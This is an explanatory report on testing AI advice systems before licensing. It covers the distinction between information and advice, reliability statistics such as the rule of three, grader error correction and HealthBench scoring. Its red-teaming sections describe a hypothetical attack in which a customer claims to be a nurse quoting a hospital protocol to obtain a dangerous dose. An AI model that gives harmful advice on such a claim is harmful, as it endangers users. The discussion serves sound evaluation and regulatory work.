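# Testing AI Advice Systems Before Licensing: Performance Tests and Red-Teaming

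## Advice systems, tests and licences

An AI advice system is software, built around a language model, that recommends what a particular person should do about a problem, such as whether to see a doctor tonight, contest an eviction or draw on a pension. People who give such advice for a living usually need a licence. Most of these systems reached the public without one, and regulators now have to decide whether to allow them, on what terms and on what evidence.

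Much of that evidence comes from tests. Testers can give a system cases that resemble everyday use and count how often it advises well, or they can try to make it advise badly. Someone still has to decide what results are good enough for a licence, and for which tasks.

### Information and advice

The law in this area relies heavily on a distinction between general information and advice on one person's circumstances. "What are the side effects of ibuprofen?" is a request for information, since the answer is the same for everybody and a leaflet can supply it. "I take warfarin and my knee hurts; should I take ibuprofen?" is a request for advice. Warfarin slows clotting and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, so a sensible answer depends on facts about the person asking. The same distinction applies to legal and financial questions. How many days a tenant has to answer an eviction notice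 is information, while whether a particular tenant should answer it or move out is advice. Similarly, the tax due on a pension lump sum is information, but whether someone should take theirs at 58 to clear the mortgage is advice.

American courts have worked out the distinction between legal information and legal advice in most detail, because people without lawyers bring questions to their clerks all day. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2022), by the writer who proposed the distinction for court staff in 1995, counts 38 states and the District of Columbia that have built guidance or training on it. Clerks may answer questions that start with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", but must not answer "should" or "whether" questions. *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information* (Mann and Calhoun, 2025), from a training course for Arkansas courts, adds that advice applies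 the law to an individual's specific facts. The label matters because anyone may give legal information, as the State of Indiana's *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* tells librarians and case managers.

The courts drew this line to keep clerks impartial. They were not worried about bad information, according to *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, since lawyers themselves ask clerks to explain procedure. With a chatbot, the concern is accuracy rather than impartiality, because it has no courtroom neutrality to lose and may well be wrong. So the clerks' rule is useful for recognising advice, but not for deciding how good the advice has to be.

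The line is not sharp either. Minnesota lets court staff run a child support calculator on a parent's own assumed figures, which is already more tailored than a leaflet. Britain has gone further and created a legal category in between. Firms there have been able to offer "targeted support" on pensions and investments since 6 April 2026, as the law firm Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap* explains. Lovegrove's *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22* describes it as more personal than generic guidance but short of a personal recommendation, and firms need a new permission to provide it.

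Conversation makes the boundary between general information and personal advice harder to police. Users volunteer their age, medicines and debts, and within a few messages the answers become specific to them. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, published in August 2026 by the professional regulators' association CLEAR, summarises an opinion piece that makes the same complaint about medicine, law and finance. For testing, it seems best to treat a system as giving advice if it recommends a course of action to someone based on that person's facts, whatever its disclaimer says.

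### The system and the model inside it

An advice system consists of a model and its instructions, retrieved documents, filters and tools. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than a hundred scientists and officials discussed, similarly defines the model as the program that turns inputs into outputs and the system as the whole assembly that people use.

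Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a painkiller adviser on its website. The chain gives the model written instructions ("ask about other medicines first"), and software supplies it with a sheet of drug interactions. A filter blocks replies that mention overdose, and a tool looks up the customer's prescriptions. Any of these parts can spoil a good model's advice. The interaction sheet may be two years old, or the filter may delete the sentence that warns about exceeding the dose. A part can also make up for a mediocre model's weaknesses, as the instruction to ask about other medicines might.

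A score from testing the bare model is therefore evidence about only one component, and it can overstate or understate how well the full system performs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act through tools, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because unsafe behaviour can emerge from tools, memory or retrieval even when the underlying model behaves well. Testing the full system helps, but the Singapore document acknowledges that researchers still find it hard to infer real-world behaviour from laboratory evaluations of any kind.

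### How often it fails, and whether someone can make it fail

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, follows an international standard in defining reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failing, for a set time and under set conditions. For an advice system, reliability can conveniently be expressed as the probability that the system advises acceptably under stated conditions of use.

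A little notation shows what goes into it. Let *c* be a case that a user might bring, *p(c)* the share of real use that consists of such cases, and *a(c)* the chance that the system handles that case acceptably. Then reliability, *R*, is

*R* = Σ *p(c)* × *a(c)*

with the sum running over all the cases within the stated use. The term *a(c)* has to be a chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

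Two systems with the same *R* can fail in very different ways. One might handle 70% of cases correctly every time and fail the other 30% every time, while another has a 70% chance of success on every case. The first system's operator can find the cases it fails and send them to a person, but the second's operator can't predict which cases will fail. Researchers at Princeton University make this point in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drawing on a study in which they ran each task five times on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They report that between early 2024 and late 2025, newer models grew steadily more accurate, while consistency and related qualities improved only marginally. The tasks were general ones such as customer service, the researchers call the findings preliminary, and newer models have since been released. But the lesson that a single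 run per case is not enough also applies to advice systems.

A performance test estimates *R*. The tester collects cases meant to represent ordinary use, gives them to the system and counts the acceptable answers.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs that make the system fail. A red-teamer looks for any case with a low *a(c)*, however small *p(c)* is. Suppose the painkiller adviser recommends a dangerous dose whenever a customer claims to be a nurse quoting a hospital protocol. Anyone who knows to make this claim can produce the failure at will. But if one customer in a hundred thousand would make it by chance, the flaw makes almost no difference to *R*, and a performance test with a thousand cases will very probably miss it.

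Whether a failure is accidental or induced matters because only accidental failures recur at a fairly steady rate. A customer who forgets to mention that she takes warfarin, for example, may get bad advice by accident. The frequency of induced failures depends on who is trying to cause them, what access they have and what they want (red-teamers call a statement of this a threat model), and it can jump overnight once somebody posts a working trick online. A low failure rate in ordinary use therefore gives no assurance about induced failures. Similarly, a red team that breaks a system has shown that a failure is possible, but has not measured how often patients or clients will encounter it.

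Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs are altered, unusual or hostile. A system can be reliable without being robust if it does well on tidy questions in standard English but badly on misspelled ones. A system that is mediocre on all of these inputs can still be robust. The Princeton researchers count robustness as one of four ingredients of reliability, whereas NIST defines the two separately. I think separate definitions suit a regulator better, though engineers differ on this, because a permit can state its conditions of use, require a certain *R* within them, and treat performance outside them separately.

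A pilot by NIST (2025) gives some idea of how much results can differ when one system is tested in different ways. Testers examined three chat applications, which planned trips, discussed television series without spoilers, and planned meals. None gave professional advice, though a meal planner that must respect a nut allergy comes fairly close. Each application went through a fixed list of prompts, red-teaming by people told to make it break its rules, and field testing by people who used it for a task. In all three tests, annotators judged whether the application had broken its rules, either by releasing what it should withhold or by withholding what it should release. NIST converted these judgements into risk scores, with 10 as the worst possible.

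| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, so each row has to be read on its own. The trip planner and the television guide each scored worst under red-teaming. The meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts and best with ordinary users. The likely reason is that its list had only eight prompts, some of them deliberately awkward, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Such a list is not a sample of everyday use, and a fixed list is not a performance test merely because nobody is attacking the system.

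### What a licence settles

A licence is a regulator's permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. The regulator decides who may do the work, which tasks they may perform (the scope of practice), who must supervise them, how long the licence lasts, and what conduct will lead to suspension. These terms can be quite specific. In some American states, a nurse practitioner may prescribe medicines only under an agreement with a physician, while in others a nurse practitioner may prescribe independently.

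The law article *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* says that licensing is meant to ensure competence, since clients cannot judge for themselves the knowledge they are paying for. Discipline supports this aim after the licence is granted, but here software is less comparable to a human professional. The threat of losing a licence may keep a doctor to professional standards, but the article doubts that it would make a machine-learning system change its behaviour. Suspension can still take a dangerous system out of use and frighten the company that sells it.

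Regulators can also authorise a product for a stated use or temporarily exempt it from a rule. When the US Food and Drug Administration clears a medical device, it permits a company to market the device for a stated purpose, and the doctor who relies on it keeps her own licence and responsibility. Utah grants temporary exemptions through a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement, which relaxes named rules for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. A product can receive this sort of exemption without having met the ordinary standard, and often the purpose is to find out whether it can. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo's observation that society has sometimes waived certification for technology that proved capable under supervision, and adds that the waiver may be acceptable only temporarily.

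Proposals to license AI systems like human professionals would extend the first of these instruments to software. These proposals would need the most evidence, because a professional's scope of practice is broad, while a product's stated use can be narrow.

### From test to decision

Two recent NIST drafts set out how to organise the testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own aims. A regulator must then also compare the result with a standard and set conditions. The pharmacy's painkiller adviser can illustrate the whole process.

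Testing begins by defining how the system will be used. For example, a chain might specify that its adviser will serve adults who write in English and are buying for themselves, and that it must send pregnant customers to a pharmacist. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the system meet people's needs. If the chain forgot to include pregnancy in the specification, the adviser could pass every verification test and still be unfit for sale. Marks (2026) warns about this kind of problem in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, where he says that completing a process is different from understanding the evaluation.

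NIST advises evaluators to pair any accuracy figure with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use. For the pharmacy, that means real customers' questions, including their misspellings and missing facts, in roughly the proportions the pharmacy receives them. Cases that pharmacists write from memory will have fewer of these flaws and will probably be easier.

The testers then run the complete system, record the version of every part, and put each case to it more than once. A grader, either an expert or another model, judges whether each answer is acceptable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes that automated evaluations often use a language model as grader, which makes large numbers of results manageable and keeps the marking consistent. But a consistent grader will still misjudge answers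 if the answer key is wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in a customer-service benchmark that made systems look overconfident when they had solved the task.

The testers use the grades to estimate the failure rate, with a margin of error. They should also describe the failures, because a simple average counts recommending a more expensive brand the same as causing a stomach bleed, and no regulator would treat the two alike.

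A test can measure how often a system fails, but the regulator must judge which standard to compare that rate with. The regulator might set a maximum failure rate in advance, or compare the system with pharmacists on the same cases, or with customers who have only the leaflet. A system that fails 3% of the time could do worse than the pharmacists but better than the customers.

Licence conditions depend on where the test evidence is strong and where it is weak. The Princeton researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone, so a regulator might allow the adviser to draft replies for a pharmacist before allowing it to answer customers directly. Red-team findings don't provide a failure rate, but they may persuade the regulator to forbid advice on codeine, for example, until the supplier has fixed a known weakness.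 If the supplier later replaces the model with a newer one, the earlier performance estimate applies to a product that customers no longer use, so the regulator has good reason to require a new test before the change goes live.

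## How many test cases a reliability claim needs

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its painkiller adviser on 250 customers' questions, and the pharmacists who mark the answers find no mistakes. The true failure rate is probably still above zero. A system that gives bad advice once in 500 conversations would get through 250 of them without a mistake about 60% of the time. The chain can therefore claim only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends mainly on how many cases it tested.

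### A test without failures

Let *f* be the true failure rate, which is 1 − *R* in the earlier notation. If the cases are independent random draws from real use, each one passes with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

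(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for more than about 30 cases the upper limit is close to 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. A high limit here reflects a small number of operations and isn't evidence that the surgeons were more dangerous.

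For the painkiller adviser, 250 cases without a failure give an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate, and 1,250 give 0.24%. A claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If a pharmacist takes five minutes to mark each answer, that is 2,500 hours of marking.

The 95% confidence level is a choice. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars, gives the general formula *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) for any confidence level *C*, and mentions that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. At 50% confidence, the same 250 clean cases would support a maximum failure rate of 0.28%, while at 99% they would support only 1.8%. A supplier's claim about the maximum failure rate is therefore incomplete without the confidence level.

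Calculating the probability that the true rate lies below the limit requires a starting opinion about the system, which the test results then revise. The 95% calculation doesn't include one, so the 95% is not that probability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) prefer this Bayesian approach in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They show that an observer who starts out knowing nothing, and then sees a program run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. On that reasoning, after 250 clean answers there is about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 250.

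A more favourable starting opinion gives a more favourable result. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using whatever is already known, partly because different ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting advice. This is a problem for a regulator because the result may depend mostly on the supplier's opinion. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

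### Allowing for failures, and fixing them

A rule of "no failures in 250 cases" can reject systems that meet the required standard. An adviser with a true failure rate of 0.5%, below the 1.2% limit, has only a 29% chance of passing. The regulator can allow a failure if it requires more cases. For example, a supplier can show a rate below 1% with 299 cases and no failures, or with 473 cases and one failure. But the tester has to fix the number of cases and the number of failures allowed in advance. Otherwise, the supplier can keep adding cases until the system passes by chance.

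Estimating a system's failure rate takes more test cases than showing that the rate is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% of its value takes about 96 observed failures, so more reliable systems need more cases. A 1% failure rate requires 9,600 cases, and a rate of one in 10,000 requires nearly a million.

If a test finds a failure, the supplier will want to fix it and leave it out of the count. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program becomes, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. The warning seems at least as relevant to a language model, where adding one sentence to the instructions may change the answers to unrelated questions. After a fix, the count should therefore restart at zero and the test should use new cases. For the same reason, a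 regulator that reviews a product in phases, as Utah does with AI prescription renewals, can add the phases together only if nobody changes the product between them.

Sometimes a claim requires too many test cases to run. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers add separate safety mechanisms instead of trying to prove that the software is more reliable than that. The pharmacy could similarly add a simple rule that sends anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency number before the question reaches the model.

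### Rare cases inside a good average

Say that 2% of the adviser's customers describe an emergency, such as an overdose, and the other 98% ask routine questions. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the two:

*f* = 0.98 × *f*(routine) + 0.02 × *f*(emergency)

If 2% of cases are emergencies, an adviser that handles every routine question well but mishandles one emergency in ten has an overall failure rate of 0.2%. A random sample of 250 cases contains about five emergencies, and this adviser has a 59% chance of getting all five right. If it does, the chain could truthfully report that the test showed an overall failure rate below 1.2%, although five correct answers can't rule out a 45% failure rate on emergencies.

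| Clean cases in total | Upper limit, all cases | Emergencies among them | Upper limit, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 5 | 45% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 25 | 11% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 600 | 0.5% |

Road deaths show the same pattern. Kalra and Paddock use an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, but the rate for motorcycles is about 23.

The chain can solve this by sampling the two groups, or strata, separately. Showing that the adviser mishandles fewer than 1% of emergencies requires testing 299 emergencies without a failure. A random sample would need about 15,000 cases to contain that many. Instead, the chain can search its records for 299 emergencies and test them alongside a smaller sample of routine questions. It can then combine the two failure rates, weighting each by its group's share of real use.

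Separate rates also help when the system moves to a new setting. A night-time helpline where 10% of callers have an emergency can recalculate the average using that percentage. This works only if the helpline's emergencies resemble the pharmacy's. Littlewood and Strigini doubted such transfers in general, because they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

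Upper limits need more care than estimated rates, because averaging them exaggerates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three on this ground. If a tester finds no failures in 250 cases of each of ten equally common kinds of request, the upper limit for each kind is 1.2%, and so is the average of the limits. But the 2,500 cases together support an overall limit of 0.12%. Averaging the ten limits assumes that the tester was very lucky in all ten groups at once. A regulator should therefore ask for a limit on each important group and a separately calculated overall limit.

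### Several runs of the same case

Running every case more than once makes a test look larger than it is. If the chain runs 250 cases five times, it gets 1,250 answers but has tried only 250 questions, and customers will ask others. The 0.24% limit for 1,250 separate cases therefore doesn't apply.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish's "design effect" gives the size of the discount. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, sets out the formula. With *N* answers in total, *m* runs per case and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same case, the effective sample size is

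*N* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1))

If the system always does equally well or badly on a given question, *ρ* is 1 and the 1,250 answers count as only 250 independent ones. All 1,250 count when failures are spread randomly across questions, because *ρ* is then 0. When *ρ* is 0.6, they count as about 370, which gives an upper limit of roughly 0.8%.

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because every answer received the same mark. It is safer to count cases and claim 1.2%. The additional runs still strengthen the claim, because the 1.2% now applies to the share of questions on which the system would fail at least once in five attempts, rather than on a single attempt.

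When a test records failures, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides formulas for "clustered" standard errors, which account for related answers. If questions are run repeatedly, the tester first averages the results for each question, then calculates the margin of error from those averages. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements the method, Miller reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a threefold difference means the test is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent answers.

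Different cases can also be related, for instance when a tester writes 50 versions of one customer's story. Even formulas that account for this clustering are unreliable when there are few stories. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters (here, stories), so a thousand cases built from 20 stories would be a poor basis for any margin of error.

### Mistakes by the grader

All of this assumes that the grader is right. Suppose instead that the grader catches a share *d* of the real failures and wrongly flags a share *w* of the good answers. The reported failure rate, *r*, is then

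*r* = *d* × *f* + *w* × (1 − *f*)

Suppose a grader with *d* = 90% and *w* = 3% checks 1,000 answers, ten of which are bad. It catches nine of the bad answers and also flags about 30 of the 990 good ones. The report then shows about 39 failures, or 3.9%, when the true rate is 1%. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real failures, because good answers far outnumber bad ones.

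Epidemiologists met this problem in screening for disease. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out the adjustment. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for the failure rate of a language model:

*f* = (*r* − *w*) / (*d* − *w*)

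In the example, (3.87% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) recovers the true 1%. The formula needs a grader that flags bad answers more often than good ones, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close.

The tester estimates *d* and *w* from a calibration set, a batch of answers that experts have also marked. When failures are rare, an error in *w* matters much more than an error in *d*. If the true false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 3%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.1%, twice as high. A ten-point error in *d* would barely change the result, which would be 1.1% with *d* at 80%.

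*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a real grader, GPT-5.4, on whether it could tell when two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points, using 164 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so *d* was 87% and *w* was 3.2%, close to the invented numbers above. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. If the pharmacy's grader had the same calibration results and reported 3.9% failures, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 3%.

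The researchers included this uncertainty in their margins of error by redrawing both the papers and the grader's error rates 10,000 times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected figure and a method for choosing which answers the experts should mark. For a system that rarely fails, the experts should mark mostly good answers, to estimate *w* precisely. Estimating a 3% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes roughly 4,500 good answers.

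Having pharmacists recheck every flagged answer would often be cheaper. In the example, they would check 39 answers per thousand, dismiss the 30 false alarms and confirm nine failures. Dividing nine by *d* then gives an estimate of ten failures, which includes the one the grader missed. The pharmacists would still have to mark a sample of the answers that passed, because nobody can estimate *d* from flagged answers alone.

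A grader's calibration may not hold for a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing it assumes the grader makes the same mistakes on both models' answers. That assumption could easily fail if the new model writes longer or more confident answers.

### No worse than a human adviser

Human pharmacists make mistakes too, so a regulator may care less about a fixed ceiling than about how the adviser compares with them. Proving that software is better than people can take a great deal of testing. Kalra and Paddock considered self-driving cars that cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Demonstrating the difference would take 5 billion miles of driving for an even chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

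They mention in passing that the number could fall if people agreed to accept cars that were at most slightly worse than human drivers. Drug trials use this approach, called non-inferiority testing. The regulator first chooses a margin, *Δ*, which is the largest shortfall it will accept. The adviser passes if the upper 95% limit on the difference between its failure rate and the pharmacists' lies below *Δ*. For an 80% chance of passing, each side needs about

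*n* = 6.18 × [*f*ₛ(1 − *f*ₛ) + *f*ₕ(1 − *f*ₕ)] / (*Δ* + *f*ₕ − *f*ₛ)²

cases, where *f*ₛ is the system's true failure rate, *f*ₕ is the humans', and 6.18 comes from the chosen levels of confidence and success.

If pharmacists fail 5% of the time and the adviser 4%, showing that the adviser is better takes about 5,300 cases on each side. Showing that it is no more than two percentage points worse takes about 590. If the two are equally good, a two-point margin needs about 1,470 cases and a one-point margin about 5,900. Giving both sides the same questions usually reduces these numbers, because both tend to fail on the same hard questions and much of the variation cancels out. Miller's paired standard errors make use of this.

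A supplier can't get the same result by running a small test and reporting "no significant difference". Suppose the adviser fails 8 of 100 cases and pharmacists fail 5 of 100. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the adviser's true failure rate could still be almost nine percentage points higher than the pharmacists'.

There is no formula for setting the margin. If human advisers fail 5% of the time, a two-point margin permits 40% more failures, or 20,000 more per million conversations. The margin should be smaller than the benefit that human advisers provide. If customers with only a leaflet go wrong 8% of the time, a system no better than the leaflet could pass with a three-point margin. Emergencies need a smaller margin than questions about which brand to buy, so they need their own sample.

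If each update only has to be within two points of the previous version, three updates could leave the adviser six points worse than the original without any version failing its test. Comparing every version with human advisers prevents this drift, although the human benchmark is itself uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that the benchmark for human drivers is uncertain because one year's record is only an estimate, many crashes go unreported, and deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. Pharmacies probably don't record all their bad advice either, so it is safer to give the same cases to the AI and to human advisers than to take the human failure rate from old records.

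### When someone chooses the inputs

These calculations assume that test cases are drawn at random from the conditions in which people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini set the same requirement for any attempt to predict a program's reliability from tests. The assumption fails for attackers, who pick whichever input works.

Even 30,000 random test cases would probably miss the trick of posing as a nurse with a hospital protocol. If one customer in 100,000 happens to use it, there is a 74% chance that none of the cases will include it. The chain could then correctly report a failure rate below one in 10,000, even if the trick worked every time.

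In the notation used earlier, the test puts a limit on the sum of *p(c)* × (1 − *a(c)*) over all cases. If a case's share of ordinary use, *p(c)*, is smaller than that limit, the system can fail on it every time without exceeding the limit. A larger sample lowers the limit, but some inputs will always be rarer still, and an attacker can use one of those.

Engineers can sometimes deal with rare conditions by testing something under more stress than it will meet in use, because a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 40. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular and often obscure combinations of events. The adviser might refuse to give the dangerous dose to customers who say they are doctors or vets, but that would be little evidence that it would also refuse the customer who mentions a protocol.

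They also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time. An operator might reasonably leave such a fault alone in ordinary use, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every minute.

Testers could draw attacks at random from a large list of known ones. If 300 of these attacks all fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the attacks on the list would work. But real attackers can write new attacks and keep trying until one succeeds.

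Even a few attackers can cause most of the failures. If one conversation in 1,000 is hostile and half of those attacks succeed, they cause five failures in every 10,000 conversations, which is five times the limit that the chain established with 30,000 clean cases.

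## Exams and expert-graded cases

The pharmacy chain's sample sizes do little to make its results reliable if the test questions are easier than its customers' questions, or if the marking is wrong. Somebody has to find realistic cases, decide what a good answer to each contains, and mark the replies. Professional exams may save some of this work, because examiners have already written the questions, agreed on the answers and set a pass mark.

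### Licensing exams

Language models have saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge, according to Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) in *First, do NOHARM*. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to full marks that the remaining differences are mostly noise. Suppose two systems would answer 96% and 97% of all possible exam questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The weaker one has about a one-in-nine chance of getting the higher mark on a 1,000-question exam.

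The same thing has happened in finance. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested models on mock papers for CFA Level III, an exam for investment professionals that 55% to 65% of human candidates typically pass. The leading models scored almost the same on multiple-choice questions, but their scores differed more on essay questions. Essays are harder to mark, though. GPT-4 and a certified human grader gave exactly the same mark on only about 70% of the essay questions.

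An overall score can also hide poor performance on one topic. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports personal finance scores by topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had near-perfect scores on many topics. But on personal income tax, scores ranged from 40% to 100% among six closed models (which only their developers can run) and from 10% to 30% among six open ones.

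Exams leave out much of an adviser's work. An exam question usually supplies every relevant fact and often a short list of possible answers. A pharmacy customer may not mention that she takes warfarin, and the adviser has to answer her without a list of options. A correct exam answer also doesn't prove that the model used the facts in the question. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did well on licensing questions about medical images without seeing the images.

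### How HealthBench scores a reply

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models on open-ended health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes a set of 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians who between them have practised in 60 countries. Software generated some of the conversations, and people trying to make models fail wrote others. OpenAI chose the conversations to be difficult, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of ordinary health conversations go wrong.

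The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Physicians have already listed what a reply to that conversation should and shouldn't contain, and given each item positive or negative points. A second model, the grader, then decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

*HealthBench*, the version of the test in Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluation software, illustrates this with a woman who is afraid of needles and low blood sugar and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. The table applies the test's criteria to three imaginary replies.

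| Criterion | Points | Full reply | Full reply with an invented fact | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safely | +7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sends her to a professional about the dose | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
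| Score | | 22/22 = 1.00 | 14/22 = 0.64 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

The reply with an invented fact scores higher than the short, accurate one. It also loses the same eight points whether the invented fact is a harmless statistic or a tenfold overdose, unless the physicians wrote a separate criterion about the dose. A regulator therefore can't judge safety from the average score alone.

Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%, so thorough replies score well, and a doctor who answers in three sensible sentences will miss many of the points. This probably explains part of the gap at the launch, when physicians writing without AI scored 0.13 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60. It would be a stretch to conclude from these scores that patients should prefer o3. Physicians who could use the models of April 2025 scored 0.48, against 0.49 for the models alone.

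Separate scores by theme are more useful for licensing, and one of them covers the 482 conversations about emergency referrals.

HealthBench also has a worst-of-*k* measure, for systems whose replies to the same question vary. The tester collects several replies to one conversation and calculates the average score of the worst reply among *k* of them. If four replies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, their mean is 0.65. The lower scores in the six possible pairs average 0.47, which is the worst-of-2 score. The worst-of-4 score is 0.2. If replies either pass or fail, and each passes with probability *a*, then all *k* pass with probability *a*ᵏ. A system that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 44% chance of doing so 16 times in a row.

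### When doctors disagree

Physicians who work on a test like this often disagree about whether a reply is acceptable. To check HealthBench's grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians on whether replies met 34 widely applicable criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items.

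Differences in strictness between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement a little by adding facts to their cases. But real customers leave facts out, so those cases would be less like the questions the system will receive.

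Simple agreement is a poor way to check the grader. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time and miss every failure. OpenAI instead uses macro-F1, which scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two scores. Each score combines how often physicians agree when the grader gives that verdict with how often the grader agrees when physicians give it. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, while GPT-4.1, the grader OpenAI chose, scored 0.709. By HealthBench's measure, physicians agreed with GPT-4.1 about as well as with one another, at 55% to 75% in both cases.

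That is good enough for ranking systems over thousands of conversations, but not for deciding whether one reply was safe. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed at a macro-F1 of 0.756. Yet their scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, more than the difference between the invented-fact reply and the short one in the table. The researchers adjudicated these differences to produce a single reference mark for each item.

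Changing the grader can change scores substantially. When Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as the grader instead of GPT-4.1, o3's score fell from 0.60 to 0.505 on 250 of the conversations. On a sample from the harder subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.02 to 0.205. The standard errors were about 0.02, so sampling is unlikely to account for the whole change. A regulator that sets a minimum score therefore has to specify the grader too.

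### Scores in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores out of 100 for the company's recent models. The figures include OpenAI's 22 September correction to Astra's scores, which it made after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
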